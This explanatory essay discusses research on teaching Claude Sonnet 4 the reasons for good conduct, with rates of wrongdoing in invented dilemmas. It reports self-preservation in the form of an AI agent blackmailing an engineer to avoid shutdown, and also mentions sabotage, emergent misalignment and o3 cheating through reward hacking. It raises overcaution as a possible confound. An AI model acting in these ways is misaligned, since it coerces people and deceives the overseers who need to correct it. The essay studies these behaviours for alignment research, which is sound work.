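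*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, makes a direct comparison using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one of these, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Averaged over this and two other kinds of dilemma, the model did the wrong thing 22% of the time.

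The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they used new examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when they made all the sets of examples the same size.

In another version of the examples, a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule for a good end, and the AI, which faces no temptation itself, gives thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations worked as well as the best of the other sets with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader test of its conduct. The training helped the model resist temptation even though the examples only showed an AI advising others. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers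 left out a step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no such training.

In both sets of temptation examples, the model learned by predicting the tokens of a good answer, and the good answers refused the same kinds of wrongdoing. One set included reasons, while the other mostly just showed the right conduct, and the models trained on them behaved quite differently. The training objective was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. Whatever the model learned from the reasons, it learned by predicting text, and what it learned affected its behavior.

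Transfer to new cases shows that the model learned something more general than "don't blackmail engineers", but not that it learned why blackmail is wrong. Thoughtful explanations may instead have taught it to play a thoughtful character, and such characters behave well in most stories. Some of the researchers' other results suggest this. Before this training, the model misbehaved more often in one of the dilemmas if the AI in the story wasn't called Claude, though the name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles together with fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers think the stories work partly by changing what the model expects an AI to be like. Emergent misalignment may be the same process in reverse, where a few bad examples teach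 the model to play a bad character in other situations too.

The measurements can't separate these explanations, because they only count how often the model does something wrong. A model that had become overcautious and refused anything dramatic would also score close to zero. Researchers could add cases in which the usual reason no longer applies. For example, the engineer might have asked the agent to tell his wife about the affair because he couldn't face doing it himself. Telling her would then not be blackmail, and a model that understood what is wrong with blackmail should recognise that. Researchers could also train a model on examples that show the same good behaviour but give irrelevant reasons, written just as thoughtfully. If it improved as much as models trained on the relevant reasons, the content of the reasons would explain little of the improvement.

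Evidence from outside Anthropic is still limited. Kasat and colleagues cite a study by Zhiyu An and Wan Du, in which reinforcement learning on structured moral reasoning improved a model's decisions in cases unlike those it had trained on. Kutasov and colleagues say their method is only part of a solution. They don't believe it would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in training that encourages it. Such training is probably why o3 cheated even though it knew what the user wanted.
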